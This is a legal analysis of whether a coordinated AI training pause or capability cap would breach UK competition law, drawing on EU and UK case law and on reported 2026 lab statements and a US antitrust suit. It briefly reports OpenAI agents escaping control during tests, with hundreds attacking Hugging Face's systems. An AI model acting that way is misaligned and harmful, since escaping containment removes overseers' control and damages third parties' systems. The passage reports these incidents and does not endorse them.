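# Would an AI development pause or capability cap breach the UK Chapter I prohibition?

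## What UK law forbids and how it sorts agreements

Section 2 of the UK's *Competition Act 1998* forbids agreements between businesses that restrict competition. Lawyers call this rule the Chapter I prohibition. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces it, and appeals go to a specialist court, the Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT). The typical target is a cartel, in which rivals secretly fix prices, share out customers or rig bids. An agreement among AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety looks quite different, and no UK court or regulator appears to have ruled on one. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) is mainly about software that sets prices. Anyone asking whether the prohibition would catch an AI pause therefore has to reason from the words of the Act and from cases about other industries, such as beef, cars, medicines, golf clubs and railways.

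In a simple case, three frontier labs (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached) agree that for six months none of them will train anything larger than its current models. Their reason is that safety testing has fallen behind what the models can do. The agreement does not cover prices or customers, and the labs announce it publicly.

This is a training pause, a commitment to stop training more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Under a capability cap, the labs instead commit not to build or release models above a stated level, measured by test results or by training compute (the total amount of calculation used to train a model), and they continue to compete below that level. The two can overlap. "Larger" in the example would most naturally mean "trained with more compute", so for six months the labs would in effect be under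 a compute cap, but they could still improve performance at the same compute with better data or methods. How much competition the agreement leaves affects how a court would classify it.

### The elements of section 2

The Chapter I prohibition applies only when undertakings act jointly, their joint action has the object or effect of restricting competition within the UK, and that action has a sufficient link to UK trade.

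An undertaking is, roughly, a business. The Act does not define the word, and courts ask whether a body carries on an economic activity, whatever its legal form. A lab with a non-profit parent, or a charter that commits it to the public good, still counts because it sells access to its models. Parliament is not an undertaking when it legislates, and a statutory pause would raise different legal questions.

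The labs must also have acted together. Section 2 covers agreements, concerted practices (coordination that falls short of an agreement but knowingly replaces independent decisions with cooperation) and decisions by associations of undertakings. In a 2023 consultation document, the CMA gives trade associations as its example of such an association. A safety standard that an industry body adopted for its member labs could therefore fall under section 2 even if the labs never signed anything among themselves. The prohibition does not cover a lab that pauses entirely on its own initiative. Whether public statements by several lab heads amount to joint action depends on the evidence.

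The words "object or effect" are alternatives, and most of the argument about an AI pause is over which one applies. A restriction by object is an agreement harmful enough by its nature that the authority need not prove its effects. The prohibition catches a restriction by effect only if someone shows that the agreement appreciably harms competition compared with what would probably have happened without it (the counterfactual).

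Section 2(1) provides for two exceptions to the prohibition. An agreement may be exempt, chiefly under section 9, if the parties prove that its benefits meet four statutory conditions. It may also be excluded under section 3, which among other things gives effect to the Secretary of State's power to take agreements out of the prohibition on public policy grounds. The annotations to the *Competition Act 1998* list orders made under this power during the coronavirus pandemic for groceries, dairy produce and Solent ferry crossings, and in 2021 for carbon dioxide and football broadcasting rights. None of the listed orders covers AI development, but a UK government that wanted the labs to pause together could use the power to make their agreement lawful, at least in the UK. The labs would then not need to argue that the agreement has no anticompetitive object or effect.

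### Why the list in section 2(2) does not decide the case

Section 2(2) gives examples of what the prohibition covers, and paragraph (b) closely fits a pause. It refers to agreements which "limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment". An agreement not to train larger models limits technical development. It probably limits investment too, since a lab that is not allowed to start a bigger training run has less reason to buy the chips for one.

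The pause is not a restriction by object merely because it matches an example in section 2(2). That section illustrates the kinds of agreement to which section 2(1) applies, but section 2(1) still requires an anti-competitive object or effect, and the list does not divide its examples between the two. It could not sensibly do so, because its wording is broad enough to cover much ordinary business. For example, two firms that set up a joint research project and agree to drop their separate ones have limited technical development. Many collaborations of this general sort do not limit competition at all, as the CMA's *Collaborating with other businesses* notes, and others qualify for exemption.

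EU case law supports the same reading. The EU treaty provision contains a nearly identical list, and a lower EU court reasoned that because the list is not exhaustive, the object category should not be read strictly. The EU's highest court rejected this, calling it "irrelevant" that the list is not exhaustive. That ruling concerned agreements missing from the list, but its reasoning also applies to agreements on it. An agreement is a restriction by object because of its degree of harm, and matching a listed description does not establish that degree.

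### The object test in Cartes Bancaires

The ruling just mentioned is the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2014 judgment in *Groupement des cartes bancaires (CB) v European Commission*, usually called Cartes Bancaires. It is the leading authority on how to identify a restriction by object. Its facts are relevant here because the agreement had a respectable stated purpose but gave businesses a reason to hold back their output.

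The main French banks created a card payment group in 1984 so that a card from one bank would work in the shops and cash machines of all the others. By 2007 it had 148 members. In 2002 it adopted three charges. Under the most important one, a bank had to pay if its share of the work of signing up shops and running cash machines was less than half its share of the cards in issue. The money went to banks that did more of the signing up. The second charge applied to new members, with a supplement for those whose number of cards tripled between their third and sixth years. The third applied to previously inactive members that suddenly issued many more cards. The group said the charges were meant to stop some banks from free-riding by handing out cards while others built the network that made the cards useful.

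The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, concluded that the established banks were trying to hold back newcomers. It based this on the formulas and found confirmation in internal documents in which leading members had discussed their aims. In the Commission's view, the charges left newcomers with a choice between paying extra and issuing fewer cards. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, agreed in 2012 that this was a restriction by object. In 2014 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside because the General Court had not explained why the charges were harmful enough to count as a restriction by object. It had explained only why they were capable of restricting competition, which meant that the prohibition might apply to them.

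Under this test, an authority first examines what the parties have bound themselves to do. It then looks at the agreement's objectives, chiefly those evident from its terms and setting. The authority may consider what the parties privately intended but does not have to, and in Cartes Bancaires the Court held that the group's intentions could not establish an anti-competitive object by themselves. Finally, the authority considers the economic and legal context, including the nature of the product and how the market is structured and works in practice. The Court added that relevant context may lie outside the market in which the alleged harm occurs. The General Court had looked only at the issuing of cards, although the number of people who hold a card and the number of shops that accept it depend on each other.

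The authority must then decide whether the coordination reveals "a sufficient degree of harm to competition" in itself. The standard example is price-fixing between rivals. Experience shows that it reduces output, raises prices and harms consumers, so proving these effects again in each case would be redundant. The Court linked this kind of harm to likely harm to the "price, quantity or quality" of goods and services. This matters for AI because the labs in the example would be limiting quality without fixing prices. The Court also said that restrictions by object must be interpreted narrowly. If the category included every agreement capable of harming competition, the Commission would not have to prove effects even when no agreement had been shown to be harmful by nature.

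If the authority establishes that an agreement restricts competition by object, it need not show that any product came to market late, that anyone paid more or got something worse, or what the parties would have done without the agreement. It must still prove that the agreement exists and explain, from its content, aims and context, why the harm is inherent. It may not use an analysis of the agreement's effects to establish a restriction by object. The General Court had examined market data and statements from banks to assess how hard it would be for newcomers to sign up more shops. The Court of Justice treated that as an assessment of potential effects, and as a sign that the charges were not harmful by their very nature.

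An authority that could treat a training pause as a restriction by object would not have to prove its effects on competition. That would be unusually useful here, because the lost product would be a model that nobody trained, and its quality, release date and price could only be estimated. If the authority could not rely on object, it would have to show that competition had in fact suffered to an appreciable extent. The Court required this for the French banks, whose case went back to the General Court for an examination of effects.

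Both sides could rely on Cartes Bancaires. The labs would point out that the French charges encouraged some banks not to exceed a certain volume of cards, which in effect limited output, but that this did not make the charges a restriction by object. They would add that the Court took the legitimacy of fighting free-riding into account when it described the charges' purpose. It held that their object was, at most, to make banks contribute to a system from which they benefited. A safety purpose might similarly affect how a court describes the object of a pause.

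The same judgment also creates a difficulty for the labs, because it confirms that an agreement can have an anti-competitive object even if it pursues a legitimate objective, though that object must still be established. The facts are also less similar than they first appear. A French bank could pay the charge and go on issuing cards, whereas a lab that keeps its word under a pause cannot train the larger model at any price. The banks shared a payment system that needed both card-issuing and the signing-up of shops to function, while the labs run rival products with no common system to keep in balance. The Court also distinguished an earlier case about Irish beef processors because their arrangements aimed to cut capacity and encourage competitors to leave the market. A pause does not aim to drive anyone out, but, as in the beef arrangements, holding back is the whole point of the deal and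 not a by-product of some other arrangement.

### Which EU rulings UK bodies must follow

Cartes Bancaires is a judgment on what is now Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Chapter I prohibition substantially mirrors that article, so EU rulings answer most of the questions the UK text leaves open. Since the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020, section 60A of the Competition Act, inserted by *The Competition (Amendment etc.) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, has governed how those rulings apply in the UK.

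Under section 60A, the CMA and the UK courts and tribunals must act with a view to avoiding inconsistency with the principles and decisions of the European Court from before that date. They need only have regard to European Commission decisions and statements from the same period. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Main developments in competition law and policy 2020* (2021) notes that UK courts can also no longer refer questions to the Court of Justice. A UK judge who is unsure whether an AI pause is a restriction by object will therefore have to decide without asking that court.

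The duty of consistency gives way if a UK court is bound by domestic precedent that points elsewhere. It also gives way if the CMA or the court thinks it appropriate to depart from the EU position in the light of one or more of these factors:

- differences between the UK provisions and the corresponding EU ones
- differences between UK and EU markets
- developments in forms of economic activity since the EU ruling
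- generally accepted principles of competition analysis, or the generally accepted way of applying them
- a later principle or decision of the European Court
- the particular circumstances of the case

Lawyers for a lab would probably rely on the third and the last of these factors. Training frontier models is a form of economic activity that hardly existed when the courts decided most of the leading cases, and "particular circumstances" is a very broad phrase. The CMA could also use the factors against a lab, for example by arguing that rivalry in research matters more in AI than it did in older industries. Any prediction of how far a court would accept either argument would be a guess, so it is safer to assume that the older EU rulings apply.

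European Court rulings made since the end of 2020 carry less weight than earlier ones. UK bodies have no duty to follow them, and under section 60A must disregard them when working out what the older principles were. But a later ruling is one of the listed grounds for departing from an earlier one, so a UK court may depart on that basis but does not have to. Commission decisions made after 2020 do not appear in section 60A and have no statutory weight. They can still persuade by the quality of their reasoning, and perhaps as evidence of how authorities generally apply accepted principles.

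The EU authorities most relevant to a pause or a cap divide as follows. UK bodies must in general keep in line with these four judgments of the Court of Justice:

- Wouters (2002), on rules of the Dutch bar, the source of the principle that some restrictions inherent in pursuing a legitimate public aim fall outside the prohibition
- Beef Industry Development Society (2008), on the Irish beef processors
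- Cartes Bancaires (September 2014), on the object test
- Generics (UK) (January 2020), on deals that delayed generic versions of the antidepressant paroxetine

These three came too late for the duty to apply:

- the Commission's car emissions decision (2021), which has persuasive value only
- European Superleague Company (2023), a Court of Justice judgment on football that also narrows the Wouters principle, and which a UK court may treat as a ground for departing from older law
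- the Commission's car recycling decision (2025), again with persuasive value only

The UK judgments on Ping golf clubs and on Network Rail are domestic law, so they carry the usual authority of the court that gave them and do not have to be sorted in this way.

In the UK, the CMA's *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023) replaced the European Commission's older guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

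### Reaching labs based in the United States

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in the United States, and much of the computing that a pause would stop takes place there. Until the end of 2024, that might have given them a defence, because section 2(3) of the Act confined the prohibition to agreements that the parties implemented, or intended to implement, in the UK. Three American companies that agreed not to start training runs in American data centres could have argued that there was nothing to implement in the UK. The argument would have been weaker if one of the three was Google DeepMind, whose researchers work largely in London, or if the deal also restricted which models the labs could offer to UK customers.

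The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* removed section 2(3) with effect from 1 January 2025. The prohibition still covers an agreement implemented in the UK if it may affect UK trade. It now also covers an agreement not implemented in the UK if it is likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on trade within the UK. According to the official notes on the Act, under *Territorial extent and application*, this is meant to cover agreements implemented abroad. The change does not apply to agreements made before it came into force, but it would apply to a pause that labs agree on now.

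The six-month pause would have a foreseeable effect in the UK, since the labs know that they have large numbers of UK users. Whether the effect would be substantial depends on how much UK business relies on getting better models, but a substantial effect would be hard to deny with three leading labs involved. The labs' best argument is that the effect would not be immediate, because a pause on training withdraws nothing from sale and only delays a model that might have reached customers some months later, after testing. But the Act requires only that such an effect be likely, and a delay that follows directly from the agreement, without any intervening decision by someone else, could well count as immediate even if customers feel it later. The labs' argument would be weaker for a cap on release, because a cap keeps a model from customers directly. No court has considered these questions in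 an AI case.

An authority that relies on this route must address the pause's effect on UK trade, even if it treats the pause as a restriction by object. That effect establishes only that UK law applies, and showing it is easier than proving harm to competition against a counterfactual.

The CMA can also compel overseas companies to produce documents and information, as the Court of Appeal held in a case against Volkswagen and BMW (explained in Bristows' *DMCC Act the CMA gets a boost*). The 2024 Act then strengthened that power in statute, according to Travers Smith's *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. EU competition law applies separately to agreements that affect trade within the EU, so the same pause could face two investigations under different binding precedents.

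### What follows from a breach

Section 2(4) makes a prohibited agreement void, so a lab that kept to the pause could not sue one that broke it. The CMA can fine each business up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, and individuals can be disqualified as directors or even convicted of a crime, as the CMA reminded businesses in 2026. People who suffered a loss can claim damages in the High Court or the CAT, which must accept the CMA's infringement decision once it is final. The 2024 Act also allows exemplary damages (sums above the actual loss) in individual claims over particularly egregious breaches, according to Travers Smith's *What does the new DMCC Act mean for Private Litigation?*. A pause that the labs announced openly and adopted for safety reasons would be unlikely to lead to exemplary damages.

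## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI, and whether they form an agreement

No group of frontier labs appears to have signed a pause like the six-month one in the example. But in 2026 the heads of the largest labs publicly called for slower development and endorsed one another's calls. Within a week, four of the labs' customers had sued in California, alleging an illegal pact. These events are the best available material for examining when labs that talk about slowing down have acted together in the sense section 2 requires.

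### The public exchange

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American dates to 4 June 2026, is about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and build its own successor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause for a time if other labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, provided that systems existed for checking on them. Anthropic thought that a pause by one lab alone would only change which lab was in front.

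The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. That month, OpenAI lost control of about 1,200 AI agents during a test. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave that incident and the approach of recursive self-improvement as his two reasons for an essay on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though he added that this did not mean halting training. He proposed three steps:

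- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Labs in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei described some forms of the second as "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he asked the US government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law (US competition law) to cover "certain kinds of safety conversations". As Holland & Knight describes it, the second step goes well beyond conversations and could include limits on training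 compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. A limit on compute would be a capability cap.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied favourably on the same day, but they did not all accept the same thing. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes them as endorsing "variations" of the proposal. Altman announced that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk suggested that labs test one another's models before release, according to the London law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the whole approach, saying that labs already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

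Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work on giving people confidence in safety, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed that the company had already been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. He compared this to the aviation industry, where competitors have long cooperated on safety, according to TechCentral.ie. That timing would mean that the three labs were in private contact before Amodei published his essay. Fladgate adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding contract to stress-test each other's commercial models. None of these accounts mentions talks between the labs about how fast to develop new models.

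### The pauses that labs made alone

By then, OpenAI had stopped some of its own work. According to Holland & Knight, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) and work on its next model, Astra, after the Hugging Face incident. Fortune reported a second training pause in late September, after agents again escaped from a closed test environment. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not meet the company's safety standards in internal tests.

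Anthropic's delay became widely known on 30 November. The company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continued and that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if security work fell behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and presented Anthropic's new measures as voluntary and unilateral.

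Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that the delay was not entirely news, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. It also objects that nobody outside the company can check when training was originally due to start. That is a fair criticism of the delay as a safety measure, but it helps Anthropic a little under competition law, because a pause that rivals cannot verify is a poor basis for an agreement.

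Amodei also wanted Congress to pass a law that, according to Tech Trenches, would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. UA.News reports that a few hours after his essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. If the labs adopted such limits among themselves, without waiting for legislation, they would be agreeing a capability cap.

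### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States. They rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US ban on agreements in restraint of trade. They allege that they will get less for their subscriptions because models will improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They seek triple damages and an injunction.

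The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or meeting minutes. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they say the labs' pact was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as proof that the labs knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent.

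The waiver argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company that says it needs permission to coordinate has given some reason to think it has not yet done so. Altman's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs, although companies can give the public confidence in safety without slowing down. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not, in the words CBS News quotes, "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not accuse the labs of inventing their safety concerns. They also do not object to the labs asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

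These are allegations, and no ruling on them appears to have been reported by early December 2026. A US ruling would not bind a UK court. The American statute also requires a "contract", "combination" or "conspiracy", while section 2 of the UK Competition Act extends to concerted practices, so a failure to prove an agreement in the California case would not decide whether section 2 applies.

### What officials have said

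US officials showed little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with such an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading labs could use it to keep out newcomers. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. A legal analysis on Mondaq reports these remarks and those of two former officials. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that AI had no exemption from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of Woodward's division, argued that labs need no exemption for genuine collaboration on safety and security because antitrust law does not forbid it.

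Kanter's point does not extend to an agreement on pace. The Justice Department was considering new guidance, and Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats. According to the Mondaq analysis, that statement concerns technical matters such as threat signatures and defensive measures, and does not resolve how the law would treat coordination on capabilities or release dates. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff is similarly limited. TechCentral.ie describes the bill's exemption as covering shared data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage.

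UK and EU competition authorities do not appear to have commented on the September exchange. The CMA (2026) issued a statement when Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK in November, but it was about consumer protection law. According to Fladgate, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in September that she would invite the main labs to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". The labs could not safely treat this as permission, because under settled EU case law businesses remain responsible for an agreement that a public authority merely encourages. They have a defence if the law requires the conduct or leaves them no room to compete.

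### When separate companies are acting together

To find an agreement under section 2, the courts look for a concurrence of wills, which exists when at least two businesses share an intention to behave in a particular way on the market. The agreement can take any form and needs no contract, signature or means of enforcement.

In the leading case on tacit agreement, the drug company Bayer cut supplies of a heart medicine to French and Spanish wholesalers to stop them from reselling it in the UK, where prices were higher. The European Commission argued that the wholesalers had tacitly agreed to the policy by continuing to buy from Bayer. The EU courts rejected this because the wholesalers had tried to get around the policy and had not shared Bayer's aim. In 2004 the Court of Justice explained that tacit acceptance is possible only if one party's expressed wish amounts to an express or implied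 invitation to pursue the anti-competitive goal jointly.

A concerted practice requires less than this. Each business must decide its conduct independently. It may watch its rivals and adapt intelligently to what they do, but it may not have contact with them that removes uncertainty about what each of them will do. In principle, an authority must show the contact, later conduct on the market and a causal link between the two. The link is usually easy to establish because the courts presume that a business which stays in the market takes account of what its competitors have told it, unless the business proves otherwise.

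In T-Mobile Netherlands (C-8/08), decided in 2009, the Court of Justice applied that presumption to a single meeting. Representatives of the five Dutch mobile phone operators had met in June 2001 and discussed cutting payments to dealers who signed up subscribers. The Court rejected the operators' argument that one meeting was too little, because the number needed depends on what the businesses want to coordinate. A complicated cartel may need regular contact over a long period, but one meeting can be enough for a one-off change to a single aspect of competition. It did not matter that the operators had discussed dealers' pay rather than customers' prices.

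A pause fits that description closely. For example, a commitment not to start a larger training run before June is a one-off change to one aspect of competition, and three executives could agree on it in an afternoon. A permanent cap with test thresholds would probably require more contact. T-Mobile was decided before 2021, so the duty of consistency in section 60A applies to it.

UK courts have been just as strict. In Balmoral Tanks, a maker of water tanks attended one meeting with competitors in 2012 and declined to join their price-fixing cartel, but exchanged information about prices with them. The CMA fined it £130,000 for the exchange alone, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2019. A lab that refused to join a pause could therefore still break the law by discussing its training plans with competitors.

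### Announcements that are really meant for rivals

These cases involved private meetings, whereas Amodei and his rivals spoke publicly, which helps them to some extent. In the Wood Pulp case of 1993, the Court of Justice considered producers who announced their prices to customers in advance. It held that such announcements did not in themselves reduce each producer's uncertainty about what the others would do, and that parallel behaviour proves concertation only if there is no other plausible explanation.

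The European Commission's Container Shipping case came closer to the limit. Container lines regularly announced planned price increases a few weeks ahead, usually giving only the amount and the date. The Commission was concerned that these announcements gave customers little information, since they omitted the full price and did not bind the carrier. They could still let carriers test, at little risk, whether competitors would follow. In 2016 fourteen carriers promised to publish fuller prices, to treat them as binding maximums and to announce them no more than 31 days ahead. The Commission accepted the promises without finding an infringement, so the case shows what worries an enforcer but does not establish that the carriers broke the law.

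The CMA accepts in its 2023 guidance on agreements between competitors that businesses can exchange sensitive information through public statements. The Commission described a pattern very like September's in its earlier guidelines. Under those guidelines, a truly public announcement by one company would not normally be a concerted practice, but if competitors responded with their own announcements, the replies could be a way of reaching a common understanding.

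A useful test from Container Shipping is who gains from the information. Customers gain from knowing that a model will be late. Knowing that it will be late only if two other companies also delay theirs helps customers much less, but helps those two companies a great deal. Unlike freight rates, though, AI policy interests legislators, employees and the public, and an essay asking Congress to act has an obvious audience besides rival labs.

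### A lab that pauses alone

OpenAI's pauses and cancelled release fit this pattern on the reported facts. OpenAI stopped work because of a problem with its own systems, and Section 2 does not apply to that, even if OpenAI hoped others would follow its example. Anthropic's delay looks similar. Anthropic gave security and alignment (making models behave as intended) as its reasons, and the delay applied whether or not anyone else delayed. A company selling shares also has an independent reason to disclose a delay to investors.

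Several labs might also pause independently within a few weeks of each other, for example because an incident like the one at Hugging Face made them all more cautious. Under Wood Pulp, an authority could not infer coordination from the timing alone.

Private contact would weaken that defence. If the pace of training had come up even once in the safety talks Lehane described, and a participant later delayed a run, an authority could use T-Mobile to presume that the conversation had influenced the decision. The lab would then have to prove otherwise. There is no public evidence that this happened, but a lab that plans to pause by itself should record its reasons at the time and keep its training schedule out of safety meetings.

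### "I will if you will", accepted in public

In a clear case, one lab announces that it will stop training larger models on 1 March if two named rivals promise to do the same, and both post their acceptance. This is an agreement because the rivals have accepted an invitation to act jointly and everyone knows what to do. It makes no difference that the labs agreed in public or that nobody could enforce it.

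The events of 2026 were less clear. Anthropic's June statement came close to an invitation, but it expressed an expectation and depended on verification systems that did not yet exist. In September Amodei asked for coordination but said that some of it would need government support. He wrote that the most effective method was regulation covering all US frontier labs. Even *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile piece in the American Conservative, quotes that passage. The replies contained firm promises about evaluators and a suggestion about testing. No lab is reported to have named a date, a level of compute or a rate of progress that it would observe.

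A competition authority would answer that an agreement can exist before its details are settled. A lower EU court has held that businesses can reach one by settling on the principle of restricting competition while they are still negotiating how to do it. If the heads of four labs shared an intention to develop more slowly than competition would have pushed them to, that might be enough. The authority could also point out that Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining came to light only after the September exchange.

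The labs' later behaviour points mostly against an agreement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay, and two further models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. OpenAI attributed its cancelled release to its own test results. On the public record, a UK court would probably not find a concluded agreement to slow down. A concerted practice is harder to rule out, because the public replies may have reassured each lab that it could be cautious without falling behind. But the cases have usually involved knowledge of what a competitor will do next month, which is much more specific than reassurance about its general attitude. Private documents showing that the labs had discussed schedules could change this assessment entirely.

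Zuckerberg's public disagreement would protect Meta, because a business that attends a meeting or receives a proposal can usually avoid liability by openly distancing itself from it. Meta is also not a defendant in *Buist*.

### Labs that exchange training schedules to verify a pause

A serious pause needs some way to check compliance, and this check carries the highest legal risk. If three labs privately told each other when their next runs would start, how much compute they had booked and how long training would take, each could estimate when the others' next models would reach the market and how capable they would be. Authorities regard such plans as among the most sensitive information that competitors can exchange. In a market with so few leading companies, sharing them would remove a great deal of uncertainty.

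The exchange would also help prove the underlying agreement. Felstead observes that, under US law, the features that make a pause work (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection) also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The same is true in the UK. If the labs have agreed to pause, the court will assess the exchange together with the pause it supports. If they have not, the exchange could be a concerted practice by itself, as it was in Balmoral.

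A better design would give the raw data to an independent auditor, who would tell the other labs only whether each participant had complied. Felstead considers a version in which each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs tests and triggers pauses. He finds this more defensible than a direct agreement but not safe, because a failed test at one lab would still restrict another's output. Using an auditor can keep schedules confidential, but it does not make the promise to pause any less of an agreement.

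The auditor could also be liable. In the AC-Treuhand case of 2015, the Court of Justice upheld the liability of a consultancy that had organised meetings and handled data for a cartel, even though the consultancy did not sell the products concerned. An auditor embedded in several labs would not be liable merely for checking their safety practices, but it could be if it knowingly carried one lab's training plans to another, or if it helped to run an unlawful pause.

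## The Irish Beef case on cutting output for a good reason

If several labs had clearly agreed to a training pause, a court would next have to decide whether the pause restricts competition by object. The labs would say that they were responding to a danger and did not want to profit from the pause. Irish beef processors made a similar argument in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), a European Court of Justice case usually called Irish Beef. They had agreed to cut capacity after consultants warned that their industry faced serious losses. The Court held that the agreement was a restriction by object.

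### The surplus and the plan to remove it

Beef processors buy cattle from farmers, slaughter and debone them, and sell the meat. By the late 1990s Ireland had far more processing plants than it needed. Before ruling, the Court received a reasoned but non-binding opinion from one of its advisers, an Advocate General. In *Opinion of Advocate General Trstenjak*, Trstenjak (2008) traced the surplus to two causes. Processors had received heavy support to build and upgrade plants regardless of demand for beef. They had also needed spare capacity for seasonal peaks, until farmers began to spread their deliveries more evenly over the year. Even at the remaining peaks, capacity exceeded the number of cattle by about 32%.

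Much of a plant's cost is the same whether it is full or half empty, so unused space makes each animal more expensive to process. In 1998 the consultancy McKinsey studied the problem for the Irish government and the industry, and recommended cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, with the remaining processors compensating those that left. It estimated the savings at 18 million Irish pounds, plus 14 million from related efficiency measures. A task force set up by the agriculture minister reached similar conclusions in 1999 and called on the industry to act.

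Ten processors, with about 93% of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) in May 2002 to do so. They planned to remove about 25% of the industry's capacity, enough to process 420,000 cattle a year. Some of them would volunteer to leave. A firm could not close its worst plant and carry on with the others. It had to leave altogether and accept these terms:

- It would not compete in beef processing anywhere on the island of Ireland for two years.
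- It would not use the land under its plants for beef processing for five years.
- It would sell its equipment only to buyers outside the island, or to the remaining firms as back-up or spare parts.

The remaining firms would lend BIDS the money to compensate those that left, and BIDS would repay the loans from a levy on the same firms. Each would pay €2 per animal up to its usual share of the cattle slaughtered, based on the previous three years, and €11 for every animal above that.

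Suppose a firm has processed its usual share of cattle for the year and could process 10,000 more, earning €8 each before the levy. At a levy of €2 it would make €60,000 on the extra cattle, but at €11 it would lose €30,000, so it would turn them away. A rival that has not yet reached its own usual share pays only €2 and can take the same cattle at a profit. Trstenjak pointed to this €9 gap in costs. BIDS described the €11 as the price of winning customers from the firms that had left. But the remaining firms were also competing for one another's existing customers, and the higher rate protected each of them from losing business to a more successful rival.

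### Why good intentions did not save the scheme

BIDS told the Irish Competition Authority about its plans before carrying them out. The Authority objected and went to court in June 2003. It lost in the High Court of Ireland, where Mr Justice McKechnie found in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another* (2006) that the scheme did not fix prices, share out customers or limit output. He also found that the Authority had not shown that the scheme would lead to a shortage of capacity or a significant rise in prices. The Authority appealed to the Irish Supreme Court, which asked the European Court whether the scheme was a restriction by object.

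BIDS argued that it wanted to make the industry more competitive and did not intend to harm consumers. The European Court of Justice replied that, even if the processors had acted "without any subjective intention of restricting competition" and only to deal with a crisis in their sector, this was "irrelevant" to whether the prohibition applied. An agreement can have a restrictive object even if it also pursues legitimate aims. The Court said the benefits BIDS relied on could count only under what was then Article 81(3) of the EC Treaty, the exemption that corresponds to section 9 of the UK Act.

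So although an authority may use evidence of bad intentions to support its case, good intentions do not take an agreement outside the prohibition. A lab might reply that its safety aim is more than a private motive because it appears in the terms of the pause, for example in a term that ends the pause once the models pass certain tests. That would help a court understand the agreement, but it would not answer the Court's further point that an agreement can have both a legitimate aim and a restrictive object.

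The Court objected that the processors had adopted a common policy to encourage some of them to leave the industry, which would concentrate it and remove almost three quarters of the excess capacity. It said the scheme plainly conflicted with the rule that each business must decide its own policy, because it deliberately replaced "the risks of competition" with practical cooperation. Without the scheme, the Court said, the processors could have raised their profits only by competing harder or by merging.

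The Court also found fault with particular terms. The €11 levy would deter some firms from exceeding their usual volume and probably lead them to freeze production. The limits on selling plants and using land would keep out newcomers, for whom taking over an existing plant would have been much cheaper than building one. These restrictions and the ban on competing would expire, but the Court held that time limits could matter only for the exemption, if at all.

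### What happened back in Ireland

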